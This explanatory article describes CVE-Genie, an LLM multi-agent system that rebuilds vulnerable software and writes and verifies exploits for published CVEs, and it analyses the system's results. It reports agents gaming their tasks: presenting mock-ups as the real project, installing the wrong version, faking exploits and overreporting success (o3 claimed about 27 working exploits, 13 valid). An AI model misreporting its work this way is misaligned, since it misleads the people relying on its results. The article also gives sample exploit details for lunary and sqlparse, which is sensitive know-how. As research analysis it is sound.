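# CVE-Genie: LLM agents that reproduce published software vulnerabilities

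## How CVE-Genie rebuilds vulnerable software and writes an exploit

CVE-Genie is a system that reproduces published software vulnerabilities without human help. The user gives it the identifier of a known flaw. A set of programs built on large language models (LLMs) then installs the flawed version of the software, writes a script that triggers the flaw, and writes a second script, the verifier, that checks whether the first one worked. Researchers at Boston University, UC Santa Barbara, Arizona State University and UNSW Sydney built CVE-Genie. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) report in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* that it reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities at an average cost of $2.77 each.

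The identifiers come from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A single entry is also called a "CVE". An entry holds a short description, the affected versions, often the class of weakness (a CWE number, such as the one for SQL injection) and links to further pages. Some links lead to a security advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and its fix, and some to the patch commit, the code change that removes the flaw. Entries are meant to get administrators to update, and they leave out most of what a person would need to reproduce the flaw, including how to install the old version, what settings it needs and, often, any working demonstration.

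Security researchers call such a demonstration a proof of concept (PoC), a script or input that only triggers the vulnerability. An attacker with a PoC still has to find a machine that runs the flawed version, get past any defenses, and turn a crash or a deleted record into something useful. In the CVE-Genie papers, "exploit" mostly means a working PoC, the weaker sense of the word. All the vulnerabilities are n-days, which are already public, usually with a patch, but still affect machines that haven't been updated.

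Vendors reproduce reported flaws to find the cause and write a fix. Researchers want many reproducible flaws for training and testing tools that detect or repair vulnerabilities, because labels that nobody has checked by running the code are often wrong. Ullah and colleagues cite a finding that half the labels in one such dataset, Devign, are wrong.

Reproducing vulnerabilities by hand is slow. For *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (2018), Mu, Cuevas and colleagues had five analysts spend 3,600 hours on 368 memory errors in Linux software, or about 9.8 hours per error. (The CVE-Genie papers attribute those hours to 43 experts, who only answered a survey.) The analysts spent part of that time retrying cases with different sources of information, so the average overstates the time needed for one straightforward attempt. They reproduced 54.9% of the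 vulnerabilities using the public reports and sensible default settings, and another 2,000 hours of debugging raised that to 95.9%. Setting up the environment and compiling the software correctly took the longest, and more than 87% of the reports lacked installation options and configuration details.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported an early result on automation. An agent is an LLM that works in steps and can use tools such as a command line, issuing a command and reading the output before choosing the next one. The paper's agent consisted of 91 lines of code around OpenAI's GPT-4, and it exploited 87% of 15 n-day vulnerabilities within five tries. Without the CVE description, it exploited only 7%. But the researchers had already built every target and dropped the flaws they could not reproduce. CVE-Genie also has to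 build the vulnerable software, which took Mu's analysts most of their time.

### From the CVE entry to a knowledge base

CVE-2024-5129, a flaw in the open-source web application lunary, is a good example to follow through CVE-Genie. NVD's *CVE-2024-5129 Detail* (2024), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes the flaw in one paragraph. Any user can delete any dataset in lunary version 1.2.2 because the software never checks whether they have permission. The paragraph names the function at fault but doesn't explain how to install or run lunary. The Spanish copy, INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5129* (2024), adds a severity score of 8.2 out of 10.

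In the first module, the Processor, a component called the Data Processor follows the entry's links to GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. It works out which versions are vulnerable and downloads the newest one. For lunary that was version 1.2.7, since the fix arrived in 1.2.8. It also collects the description, the CWE class, the patch commit and the text of any linked page whose address contains a word such as "security", "advisory" or "bounty". For closed-source software, the user has to supply the code.

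An LLM called the Knowledge Builder then condenses the collected text into a structured summary, the knowledge base, which the later agents consult. It condenses the text because an LLM can take in only a limited amount at once, and raw advisories use up that space. If an advisory has a PoC, the summary keeps it. Otherwise, the Knowledge Builder sketches what an exploit might involve.

In the lunary run, the Processor had the patch commit and a bug bounty report, which it used to build a knowledge base. It classified the flaw as missing authorization and traced it to one file, where the code deletes a dataset using only its ID. It also recorded the fix, which added a permission check and restricted deletion to datasets in the caller's own project. This is a considerable head start, because the fix shows what was missing and where.

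### Building the vulnerable version

The second module, the Builder, receives the source code and the knowledge base and must produce a running copy of the vulnerable software. It splits the job between two agents. The first, a planning agent called the Prerequisite Developer, examines the project. It can list directories and open files but cannot run or change anything. It outputs an overview of the project, a list of the files that matter for installation, the services the software depends on, and the "expected state", a description of what a finished installation should look like.

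Ullah and colleagues added this agent after early trials in which LLMs went straight to installation and had trouble with bad documentation. Lunary's README, for example, gives the wrong paths for its settings files, and without a planning step the models consistently missed the error. Reading and installing a large project in one go also tends to exceed the amount of text a model can hold.

The Setup Developer carries out the plan. It can run Linux commands, write files and set environment variables. When the flaw is in a library, it first tries to install the exact old version with a package manager, and compiles from source only if that fails. For a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library, setup needed a single install command, and the entire run took five minutes and cost $0.27.

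Lunary needed more setup. The planning agent read the configuration files and concluded that the application is a Node.js server with a PostgreSQL database. The setup agent installed PostgreSQL, wrote a correct settings file, fetched the dependencies, ran the project's scripts to create the database tables, started the server and confirmed that it was listening for requests.

A critic agent, the Setup Critic, then reads the setup agent's logs and returns an analysis, a yes-or-no verdict and, if needed, instructions for another attempt. For lunary, it accepted the build after confirming that the flawed code was present and unaltered, that the database was real, and that the server answered deletion requests from a client that had not logged in.

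All of this happens inside an isolated virtual machine. According to *CVE-Genie*, the conference version of the work (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), every run uses a fresh copy of the same Ubuntu 22.04 system, with two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory. The agents have only command-line tools, so they cannot click through a web page. They can read at most 300 lines of a file at a time, and ordinary commands time out after 300 seconds. Each agent that uses tools can make up to 60 tool calls.

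Each CVE has a budget of $5 and 45 minutes. The researchers set these limits after trial runs in which successes averaged about $2 and 18 minutes, while failures averaged up to $4 and 35 minutes. One successful trial cost $6, so the $5 cap probably cuts off a few runs that would have worked.

### Writing the exploit

The Exploiter receives the running software and the setup agent's notes on how to reach it. If the knowledge base contains a PoC, the Exploit Developer runs it, repairs it if necessary and confirms that it has the described effect. If there is none, the agent works from the source code and any clues in the patch. This can be enough even for memory errors. Ullah and colleagues report that for CVE-2024-8946, a flaw in MicroPython, the agent had no PoC but wrote a script that caused the same crash as a human-written one.

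The output is always a Python script that takes the triggering input as an argument and includes comments on the expected format and one working example. The form is fixed because the next module has to run the script unchanged.

In the lunary run, the agent read the deletion code, started the server and sent it deletion requests without logging in, using randomly generated dataset IDs. The server returned a success code. The NVD entry's wording is "any user", but the request needed no account. The finished script takes a dataset ID, sends one deletion request without credentials and prints the reply.

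Another critic, the Exploit Critic, reads the logs and checks whether the script hits the flaw that the CVE describes, whether it could plausibly work outside the test machine, and whether the agent tampered with the installation to make the exploit easier. It accepted the lunary script. Because the script used a random ID that matches no dataset, the server's response proved that it accepted unauthorized requests, but not that a real record would be deleted. The verifier has to test that. The complete run, including the verifier, cost $1.68 and took 20 minutes.

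### Choosing the models, and the ways they cheated

Any capable LLM could fill each of these roles, but the choice mattered a good deal. Ullah and colleagues compared ten models on 60 CVEs, all published after the newest model's training data ended in January 2025, so no model could have memorised them. Forty came from the 25 weakness classes that MITRE, the organisation behind the CVE catalogue, ranks as most dangerous, and the other 20 were drawn at random from the remaining classes. The set covered 56 projects and 18 programming languages.

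The strongest models were too expensive to use for building the software, because installation takes many steps and a model such as OpenAI's o3 could cost $10 to $20 on a single CVE. Among the cheaper models, OpenAI's o4-mini did best, correctly building 32 of the 60 projects with about 20 tool calls each. The researchers checked the builds themselves by comparing the logs with the official installation guides, confirming version numbers and testing that servers responded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly gave up, Qwen 3 often described the installation steps without carrying them out, and Gemini 2.5 Flash issued commands full of syntax errors.

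The logs also showed o4-mini and its rivals taking shortcuts. Three recurred:

- When an installation failed, the model wrote a simplified imitation of the project and presented that as the real thing.
- It installed the latest version of a package, in which the flaw no longer exists, instead of the vulnerable one.
- It started a server and assumed that the server was running, without checking.

The exploit stage had similar problems, including fake exploits, scripts that attacked a mock-up, and scripts that triggered something other than what the CVE describes. Mock-ups are the most troublesome because an agent that writes its own imitation of lunary can also write the vulnerability into it. The exploit will then work on the imitation without showing whether it works on lunary itself.

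The researchers wrote these patterns into the critics' instructions, which made the critics better at catching cheating than the developer agents were at correcting it. Developers usually fixed small faults, such as a missing check, after one round of feedback, but often still had a mock-up of the project after five. CVE-Genie therefore allows one round of feedback for building and one for exploiting, and abandons that attempt if the result is still bad.

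The researchers chose o3 to write exploits because advisories narrow the task, and fewer steps keep an expensive model affordable. On its own, o3 produced 13 valid exploits out of what appear to be 27 that it reported as working. If so, about half of the developer agent's reports of success were wrong, which is a strong reason to use a critic. As a critic, o3 rejected correct exploits over code formatting and Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted nearly everything, so the researchers used o4-mini instead. With o3 as developer and o4-mini as critic, the Exploiter produced 16 valid exploits from the 32 working builds, including three repaired after the critic's feedback.

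Of the 60 CVEs, 28 dropped out before any agent had tried to exploit them, and 16 more dropped out afterwards. Some of the early losses were due to chance. When the researchers later ran the whole system repeatedly on the same 60 CVEs and read 25 of the runs, they traced most of the variation to the Builder. In one run, the setup agent had changed the system variable that controls where Linux looks for programs, which made every later step fail. A clean retry succeeded. The gains from repeated runs levelled off by the seventh.

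The researchers used the 60 CVEs to pick the models and write the critics' instructions, so results on this set probably overstate the system's performance somewhat.

### Whether the division of labour matters

To test whether splitting the work among so many agents is worth the added complexity, Ullah and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. They used 15 of the 60 CVEs, all with complete information, that the full system had reproduced consistently in its first three rounds. They deliberately chose easy cases, so the full system's score of 15 out of 15 follows from the selection.

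Without the Knowledge Builder, every agent received the raw text, and the system reproduced 9 of the 15 cases. Agents ran out of context more often, and exploit failures rose by 30%. Without the planning agent, the system reproduced 13. The setup agent hit its tool-call limit more often when it had to both explore and install, but a difference of two cases in 15 could easily be chance. The README errors are stronger evidence of the planning agent's value.

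Removing the feedback loops reduced successes far more, by ten cases, leaving only 5. This result covers the entire pipeline, including the verifier stage, which normally gets up to five retries, so it does not measure how much the single rounds of feedback in the Builder and the Exploiter contribute. The drop is large even for a sample this small, and most of these runs evidently needed at least one correction.

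The last variant replaced the whole team with one o3 agent, which reproduced none of the 15. Ullah and colleagues list this result among their main contributions, as evidence that even an advanced model fails without their framework. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the single agent had no critic or feedback loop, although it had the same tools, all the CVE information and instructions to go through the same stages. Removing the feedback loops alone had already reduced the full system's reproductions by ten, so the fair comparison is 5 against 0, not 15 against 0. The single agent was also limited to 100 tool calls per attempt, while the four tool-using agents in the full system can make 60 each, or 240 in total, before any retries. A single agent that had the same total budget and could rerun its own scripts against a checker would have been a better test of whether the work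 needs several agents.

The result also reflects the 2025 model used in the experiment. In the November 2026 version, Ullah and colleagues still wrote that standalone LLMs are "currently unable" to reproduce CVEs end to end. That was out of date, because single-agent systems such as NICE had already done this kind of work.

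## How each exploit is checked, and how far the check can be trusted

After the Exploit Critic accepts an exploit, CVE-Genie's fourth module, the CTF Verifier, checks whether the exploit does what the CVE describes. The module is named after capture-the-flag contests, in which players prove they have broken into a system by retrieving a secret string, the flag. For each CVE, an agent called the Verifier Developer writes a verifier that prints a flag only if the exploit triggered the vulnerability.

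### From the success signal to the flag

The agent first uses the CVE data to derive a success signal, an observable effect of triggering the flaw. For a memory error, the signal may be a report from AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts a program when it uses memory it shouldn't. For a permission flaw, it may be an outsider reading or deleting a record.

The verifier prepares the inputs and the environment, runs the exploit script, and then tests for the success signal. For lunary, it adds a dataset with a known ID to the database, runs the exploit with that ID, and prints the flag only if the dataset is gone. The agent that writes the verifier can't edit the exploit script, so it can't fix a broken exploit. It also can't run anything, so it has to write the verifier from what it reads in the files.

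CVE-Genie's flag is a fixed string written in plain text in the verifier, not a secret as in a capture-the-flag contest. It serves only as a uniform way to report a pass, so how far a pass can be trusted depends entirely on the test in the third phase.

An automatic step, the Flag Checker, runs the finished verifier. If the verifier crashes or prints no flag, CVE-Genie treats it as faulty and returns it to the agent for revision, with a limit of five attempts. This is risky because a correct verifier also prints no flag when the exploit itself is broken. The agent is then told to revise a program that was right, and the easiest way to make it print a flag is to weaken the test.

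The main safeguard against this is another agent, the Verifier Critic. It reads the verifier and the run's output, and looks for untested assumptions, missing steps and unreliable rules of thumb. In the lunary run, it rejected early verifiers that tested the exploit against an imitation server. It can send a verifier back up to five times. Once it accepts one, CVE-Genie records the CVE as reproduced and saves the two scripts with a snapshot of the virtual machine.

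### A weak verifier and a better one

CVE-2024-4340, the flaw in the Python library sqlparse, shows what the critic looks for. The library reads database queries, and its code calls itself for each level of nested brackets. A query with thousands of levels exceeds Python's limit on such calls, and the program stops with a RecursionError. An attacker may be able to crash a service that uses sqlparse by submitting such a query.

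The first verifier ran the exploit with brackets nested 10,000 deep and gave it 20 seconds. It printed the flag if the script exited with an error and its output contained the word "RecursionError". A script that printed that word and then exited with an error would have passed without calling sqlparse. The verifier also didn't check which version of sqlparse was installed, and on a slow machine the time limit could have expired before the error occurred. The Flag Checker still accepted this verifier, because the exploit was genuine and the flag appeared.

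After the critic's feedback, the agent wrote a second verifier, which stops unless the installed version of sqlparse is older than 0.5.0, the release with the fix. It runs the exploit inside its own process with no time limit, catches the error directly, and checks that the record of function calls behind the error mentions sqlparse's source file. An unrelated failure is very unlikely to pass this test, but a deliberate forgery could, because the verifier only searches the error text for the file's name, and a script can put any name into an error message.

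A version check is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a version number doesn't establish which code is running. Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, who built a similar system for *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025), ran into this with sudo, the program that lets Linux users run commands as an administrator. Their exploit failed on Debian 11 because Debian had added the fix to its package while keeping a version number that looked vulnerable. In that case the confusion only caused a failure, and they had to build the original release themselves.

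### What the critic contributes

Ullah and colleagues first tried the module on 16 exploits they had confirmed by hand. Without a critic, o3 produced 14 verifiers, 13 of them valid. With the critic, the module produced accurate verifiers for 15 of the 16 exploits, and the critic's feedback had improved four of those verifiers. The slowest case took four rounds, which is why the limit is five.

Among the models tested as critics, only o3 detected subtle flaws like those in the first sqlparse verifier, so o3 reviews the verifier as well as writing both it and the exploit. If o3 misreads a CVE when writing the exploit, it may well misread it the same way when writing and reviewing the verifier. The Exploit Critic, which runs on o4-mini, is the only check by a different model between the exploit and the final verdict.

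One variant in the ablation on 15 easy cases removed the Verifier Critic, so CVE-Genie counted a CVE as reproduced as soon as the Flag Checker saw a flag. (The variant is labeled "No Critics", but its description mentions removing only this one.) Correct reproductions fell from 15 to 8, and false reproductions rose by 47%. The other seven cases are 46.7% of the 15, so apparently every CVE still produced a flag, and nearly half the flags were wrong. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong flags runs from about 21% to 73%, but even 21% would make a flag alone unreliable evidence of a reproduction.

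This is much worse than o3's one invalid verifier in 14. The difference may be because the earlier test used only exploits already known to work, while the verifiers in the ablation also had to handle bad ones. When an exploit is bad, the Flag Checker's retries push the agent towards a weaker test. Ullah and colleagues do not say what went wrong in the seven cases, so this explanation is a guess.

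Critics can also reject sound work. Ullah and colleagues report that all the critics do this more readily than they accept faulty work. The claim does not fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which accepted nearly every exploit, but it may well hold for the critics they ended up using. A wrong rejection does less harm to a research dataset because it loses only one entry, while a wrong acceptance puts a false label into every experiment that uses the data.

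### The researchers' audit of their own results

To check the final verdicts, Ullah and colleagues randomly sampled 50 accepted and 50 failed CVEs from the large run that produced the 428 successes, then reviewed each one's build, exploit and verifier by hand. All 50 accepted cases were correct. In 12 of the 50 failures, the exploit was correct but CVE-Genie had rejected it because the agents' logs contained too little proof or detail.

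Because the sample of 50 contained no errors, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from zero to about 7%, or up to about 30 of the 428 accepted cases. If 7% of accepted cases were wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain no errors about 3% of the time.

The wrong rejections have a larger effect on the headline figure. Twelve in 50 is 24%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 37%. If 24% of all 413 failures were wrong rejections, CVE-Genie would have written correct exploits for about 99 more CVEs, raising the total to 527 of 841, or 63% (58% to 69% across the interval). These figures count working exploits. Some of the extra cases presumably lack a sound verifier, so not all of them would be complete reproductions.

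Later systems have reproduced many of the CVEs on which CVE-Genie failed, though this is weaker evidence of wrong rejections. TAILOR, described in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reproduced 34 of 79 such CVEs. It used newer models and a higher spending limit, so it may have solved cases that CVE-Genie could not. The system in *FORGE* (2026) reached at least its lowest level of exploitation on 182 of 287 CVE-Genie failures, but it used small applications generated for the purpose, which avoids the difficulty of building the original projects.

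The audit has two weaknesses. The researchers were judging their own system, and they used the same criteria they had earlier turned into instructions for the critics. Any kind of error the criteria don't cover will get past both the critics and the audit.

The audit also found verdicts that depend on the machine. Many denial-of-service flaws slow a program down or make it use too much memory without crashing it, so the verifier has to pick a threshold, such as three seconds for CVE-2024-3651 or 300 MB of memory for CVE-2025-27144. A valid exploit can exceed the threshold on one computer but not on another. Harmless input can also be mistaken for an exploit if a busy machine takes three seconds to process it.

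### The missing test on the fixed version

A tester can settle such cases directly by running the same exploit on the fixed version of the software, where it should fail. If the effect appears there too, either the fix is incomplete or, more often, the exploit has triggered something other than the flaw. This check also removes the need for an absolute threshold, because the tester can compare the running times of the two versions on one machine.

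Neither CVE-Genie paper describes such a check. It should have been possible, since Ullah and colleagues included only CVEs with a public patch. It requires a second build, which takes one command for a library like sqlparse but could take much more work for a large application. The verifiers would also need changes. The second sqlparse verifier withholds the flag on any fixed version, whatever the exploit does, so a tester would have to remove the version check for the result to be meaningful.

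*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) shows how much difference the check can make. Chen ran the full published collection, covering 102 CVEs, from a different system built by Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, and looked for signs of success such as crashes or a message that the exploit had worked. For 30 cases that showed such a sign, Chen also obtained a result on a patched build, and in 20 of them the sign appeared there too.

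One of the 20 was CVE-2020-1967, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A malformed message during the setup of a secure connection can crash a vulnerable server. The exploit produced a crash, which matched the effect Chen had written down in advance. But the script had called an OpenSSL function directly with an empty argument, which also crashes the fixed version. A comment in the script described it as a simulation.

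Chen also repeated 19 cases with harmless input, and the sign of success still appeared in 7. Only two cases in the collection passed every test, although many had not been through all of them. The exploit for the sqlparse flaw, also in this collection, passed the tests on the fixed version and with harmless input. Chen nevertheless judged that its effect did not match the one in the CVE, so a clean result on the patched build does not by itself show that an exploit reproduces the CVE.

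Twenty out of 30 probably overstates the problem somewhat. Some of the 20 relied on package archives for outdated Linux releases that did not carry the fix, so those "patched" builds may still have been vulnerable. Chen calls the results exploratory and warns against generalising from one collection. The results do not measure CVE-Genie, which is also not among the 18 other papers whose published code Chen tried to run.

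### Which errors CVE-Genie's critics already catch

CVE-Genie probably gets far fewer than two in three cases wrong. According to Chen, nearly all the cases listed as passes in the collection from Lotfi and colleagues lacked a test for the CVE's specific effect. CVE-Genie writes such a test for every CVE, and a critic reviews it. The other two critics check for mock-ups and similar shortcuts.

These errors are common. *CVE-Factory* (2026), which describes a comparable system, breaks down 145 failures found in manual checks. The largest group was mock-ups, with 52 cases. A critic that looks for mock-ups can often find them in the logs, because the agent has to write a mock-up before it can attack it.

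*POC-GYM* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows more fully how false exploits can pass a run-time test. LLM agents wrote exploits for 20 flaws in Java projects. In 338 runs, 116 exploits appeared to work, meaning that they finished normally and printed a success message. If a run also gave the agent a likely path through the code, the exploit had to reach the end of that path too. The researchers then traced which code each exploit had executed and compared it with the known location of the flaw. Only 65 of the 116 had reached it, so 44% of the apparent successes were false.

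The stricter runtime test seems to have helped. Without a suggested path, 30 of 52 apparent successes failed the later comparison, compared with 21 of 64 when a path was suggested. Gezgin and colleagues point out that the suggestion itself may account for part of that difference. The later comparison is more lenient than a check against a patched build, because harmless input can pass through the faulty code without triggering the flaw.

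Many of the false successes would have been less likely to pass CVE-Genie's checks. Some exploits contained their own copy of the vulnerable code, some had the expected result written into them, and some printed the success message regardless of what happened. CVE-Genie's critics have instructions about such fakes, and a separate agent that cannot alter the exploit writes the program that reports success.

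Another example is harder to catch by reading. CVE-2017-1000487 lets an attacker inject commands into a Java library called Plexus-utils, and an exploit was judged successful if it created a new file on the disk. One exploit created the file by using the library as intended. A verifier that only looks for the file would print the flag, and the critics would have to work out from the logs that no attack had taken place. Running the exploit on the fixed version would reveal the mistake, because the file would appear there too.

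As another safeguard, TAILOR, the system by He and colleagues, compares the exploit's behaviour with normal behaviour on the vulnerable version. For a permission flaw in a web application, it also looks for evidence that the application normally refuses the action. Such evidence would strengthen the lunary result, because a test server with its login checks switched off would let anyone delete a record, and the lunary verifier includes no request that the server should refuse. The Setup Critic is supposed to detect a misconfigured server, but it has to infer this from the logs.

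The comparisons apply only to web vulnerabilities. For other vulnerabilities, TAILOR keeps CVE-Genie's verifiers and flags. He and colleagues also replayed 51 claimed effects and reproduced 36. The other 15 are not necessarily false, since some may have failed because the replay did not restore the right accounts or data. CVE-Genie's Flag Checker does a simple replay by running every exploit again after the Exploit Developer has finished.

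Together, the critics and the clean audit make it unlikely that a large share of the 428 reproductions are false. The errors most likely to remain are exploits that only appear to work, such as one that causes a crash for the wrong reason or creates a file that ordinary use would also create. The number of such errors is unknown, but Ullah and colleagues have published the exploit and verifier scripts for all the reproduced CVEs. Outsiders could get a first estimate by running a random sample of the exploits on fixed versions of the software.

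## Results on 841 CVEs: success rates, failures and cost

Ullah and colleagues ran CVE-Genie on 841 CVEs from June 2024 to May 2025, which affect 440 open-source projects in 29 programming languages. They reran it on the CVEs that failed, then once more on those that failed again. A CVE counts as reproduced if any run succeeded. The 428 reproduced CVEs cover 267 projects and 22 languages.

The retries probably raise the success rate a good deal. In the pilot on 60 CVEs, a single pass through the stages produced 15 exploits with sound verifiers. After seven rounds of retries, the total was 38, according to the first version of the preprint by Ullah and colleagues. A single pass on the 841 CVEs would therefore reproduce fewer than 51%, perhaps far fewer.

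### Where the 841 CVEs come from

Ullah and colleagues describe the set as every CVE from those twelve months that has public source code. An entry qualifies if it links to the code on GitHub or names affected versions whose source is publicly available. They say they did not filter further by operating system, language or type of weakness.

Some other filter must have narrowed the set. The same paper reports more than 40,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, so 841 is about 2% of a year's total, and open-source software accounts for much more than that. The Linux kernel maintainers alone publish thousands of CVEs a year, with public source code and a list of affected versions, yet the set has only about 30 CVEs for all operating systems and language runtimes. The paper's ethics statement also mentions a public patch as a condition, but most kernel CVEs would meet that too. Neither the preprint nor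 the conference version explains how the list shrank to 841.

To show that the set is representative, Ullah and colleagues compare it with all CVEs from the same period. In both groups, about 55% belong to MITRE's 25 most dangerous weakness classes and about half lack a PoC. But an unexplained filter could favour software that is easy to install, and neither comparison would detect that.

The 51% success rate therefore applies to these 841 CVEs, not to CVEs in general. *the vulnerability curve bent with the ai curve*, a blog post by the security company ProjectDiscovery, wrongly reports that CVE-Genie reproduced 51% of all CVEs from 2024 and 2025. The 428 successes equal about 1% of a single year's CVEs.

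### Whether the models had seen the flaws before

The training data of CVE-Genie's main models, o3 and o4-mini, may include information about some of the vulnerabilities in the set. Ullah and colleagues conclude that the models had "zero prior exposure" because the training data ends in May 2024 and every CVE in the set is more recent. But a fix can come out months before the CVE entry. For example, the maintainers of the Python library idna released a fix for CVE-2024-3651, which is in the set, in April 2024, and the CVE entry dates from July.

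Such cases probably have little effect on the 51% success rate. The agents are given the patch and the advisory anyway, so having seen them in training would add little, and most of the twelve months fall well after the training cutoff.

The large set also seems to overlap with the 60 CVEs that the researchers used to choose models and write instructions, because CVE-2025-1215, a flaw in the text editor Vim, appears in the accounts of both experiments. Even if all 60 are in the large set and 38 of them count among its successes, CVE-Genie reproduced 390 of the other 781, or 50%.

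### Which software and which weaknesses

Success varied widely with the type of software, as a breakdown in the preprint shows.

| Type of project | CVEs reproduced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Library or framework | 163 of 224 | 73% |
| AI or machine-learning platform | 22 of 38 | 58% |
| Security tool or server | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| Command-line tool | 18 of 37 | 49% |
| Operating system or runtime | 15 of 31 | 48% |
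| Web application or backend | 171 of 383 | 45% |
| Embedded or networking software | 11 of 27 | 41% |
| Cloud or DevOps application | 13 of 33 | 39% |
| Mobile application | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| Desktop application | 6 of 34 | 18% |
| Blockchain or financial software | 1 of 13 | 8% |

(The rows add up to 839 CVEs, so the breakdown leaves out two of the failures.)

Libraries have the highest success rate, probably because they are the easiest to install. The higher figure of 78% that Ullah and colleagues give for libraries in their discussion is the share of library projects with at least one success. Rates for the smallest groups are very uncertain. For mobile applications, with 2 successes in 7, the 95% interval runs from 4% to 71%.

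The success rate for web applications depends heavily on one project, Lunary. It accounts for 35 of the 428 successes overall, more than any other project. The AI row has only 22 successes, so Lunary presumably counts as a web application. Without it, the web application rate falls to roughly 40%.

CVE-Genie reproduced 15 of 19 regular-expression denial of service (ReDoS) flaws (79%), one of the highest rates for any type of weakness. In a ReDoS attack, a crafted input makes a pattern search run for an extremely long time. CVE-Genie also reproduced 8 of 10 cross-site request forgery flaws, which let an attacker trick a logged-in user's browser into sending a request. It reproduced 11 of 21 SQL injection flaws (52%), which let an attacker insert commands into a database query. The most common weakness was cross-site scripting (XSS), which runs an attacker's code in another user's browser,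 and CVE-Genie reproduced 65 of 142 of these flaws (46%).

Part of this variation comes from the type of software rather than the type of weakness. Fifteen of the 19 ReDoS flaws were in libraries, where CVE-Genie does well on most types of weakness. XSS shows the effect more clearly because it occurs in several types of project. CVE-Genie reproduced 21 of 33 XSS flaws in libraries (64%), 44 of 99 in web applications (44%) and none of 7 in desktop applications. It also reproduced 10 of 13 leaks of sensitive information in libraries, but 7 of 19 in web applications. The agents may understand these flaws equally well in each setting but fail to get the larger applications running.

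CVE-Genie had mixed results with memory errors. It reproduced 8 of 13 heap overflows (62%), in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. That is above its average, although Ullah and colleagues list heap overflows among the flaws it struggles with. It reproduced only 3 of 10 use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released. One difficulty is that a memory error doesn't always crash the program. Unless the agents compile the software with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, the exploit may trigger the flaw without producing an effect the verifier can detect.

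### Why 413 CVEs failed

In nearly half the failures, 198 of 413, CVE-Genie reached its cost or time limit in all three runs. Ullah and colleagues attribute about 80% of these to the cost limit. About 59% of the cost overruns happened while the agents were writing the exploit and 41% while they were building the software. The time limit mostly affected compiled programs, because each rebuild can take 10 to 15 of the 45 minutes allowed.

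Poor documentation was a common reason for overspending. For example, CVE-Genie failed to build Discourse, a program for running online forums. The project's README only links to installation instructions on other pages, which the agents could not open, so they spent their budget searching the source code for clues.

The other 215 CVEs failed without exceeding the limits. Some were wrong rejections, which the researchers' audit suggests make up about a quarter of all failures. Seven could not have worked on CVE-Genie's Linux machine because four needed the Windows file system, two needed macOS features, and one needed Microsoft's web server. Others require clicking through a web page, which the agents can't do, or have a PoC only as an image or video, which they can't read.

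Many of these obstacles have little to do with understanding vulnerabilities. A larger budget, a browser and access to online documentation would probably raise the success rate even with the same model.

### What a public proof of concept is worth

About half the CVEs came with a PoC in the advisory. Ullah and colleagues list results with and without a PoC for each of the 25 most common weakness classes. In total across these classes, CVE-Genie reproduced 178 of 319 CVEs with a PoC (56%) and 117 of 271 without one (43%). The 95% interval for the difference is about 5 to 21 percentage points. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since advisories with a PoC are likely to be more detailed in general.

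The preprint reports that 231 of the 428 successes (54%) had no PoC, but the conference version reports 46%. The other 197 successes in the preprint are 46% of 428, so one of the papers probably has the two groups swapped.

The breakdown by weakness suggests that the conference version's count of successes without a PoC is more likely to be right. The breakdown covers 295 of the successes, 117 of them without a PoC. For the preprint's total to be right, 114 of the remaining 133 successes would also have to lack one. But only about 140 CVEs in the less common classes lack a PoC, so CVE-Genie would have reproduced about 80% of those and fewer than 20% of the ones with a PoC. There is no obvious reason why having a working example would lower the success rate so much. The conference version's figure gives overall success rates of about 54% with a PoC and 48% without, a smaller gap than in the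 common classes.

How much a PoC helps depends on the type of flaw. CVE-Genie reproduced 15 of 20 information leaks with a PoC and 5 of 23 without one. It reproduced 4 of 4 authentication bypasses with a PoC and 4 of 11 without. These attacks often take several steps in the right order, which a PoC lays out. For XSS, the overall rate was 46% with or without a PoC, even though the rate in web applications was higher with one (34 of 71, against 10 of 28). XSS flaws without a PoC were more often in libraries, which are easier to build.

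Ullah and colleagues also tested the value of information by removing it. They used the same 15 easy CVEs as in the ablation and allowed three runs for each.

- Without the advisory and its PoC, it reproduced 11. Most of the failures were in setup and verification, because advisories often specify the versions and settings that matter.
- Without the patch commit, it reproduced 10, even though it still had the PoC. For an authorization flaw in API Platform Core, a PHP framework, the agents searched unrelated parts of the code until the money ran out.
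- With only the CVE description, it reproduced 9.

The sample is too small for differences of one or two cases among these variants to be meaningful. The 9 successes show that a short description is sometimes enough to reproduce a flaw, but 60% is too high an estimate of the success rate for CVEs in general because the sample consisted of easy ones.

When the researchers removed the advisory for the sqlparse flaw, the cost rose from $0.27 to $0.67 and the time from five minutes to nine. The agents still found an example in the patch, where the developer had added a test that feeds the library almost the same input as the PoC. A CVE "without a PoC" may therefore still have one in its patch, so the 197 successes of this kind are less impressive than they sound.

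With only the description, the first run failed and the second succeeded with a different input. Together they took 20 minutes and cost $4.50, about 17 times the original cost. Even this was a favourable case, because the one-sentence description names the vulnerable function, the kind of input and the resulting error. The maintainers had also released the fix in April 2024, before o3's training data ends, so that data may have included information about the flaw.

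### What a reproduction costs

Ullah and colleagues report an average cost of $2.77 per CVE but don't say how they calculated it. The simplest reading is that they divided the total cost by all 841 CVEs, which would put the total at about $2,330, or $5.44 for each successful reproduction.

This total is too low to cover all three runs. About 158 CVEs (80% of the 198 overruns) hit the cost limit, apparently in every run. At $5 a run, those alone would have cost about $2,370, which exceeds the total before counting the other 683. The $2.77 is more likely the average for a single run. It also lies between the average costs of successes and failures in the trial runs.

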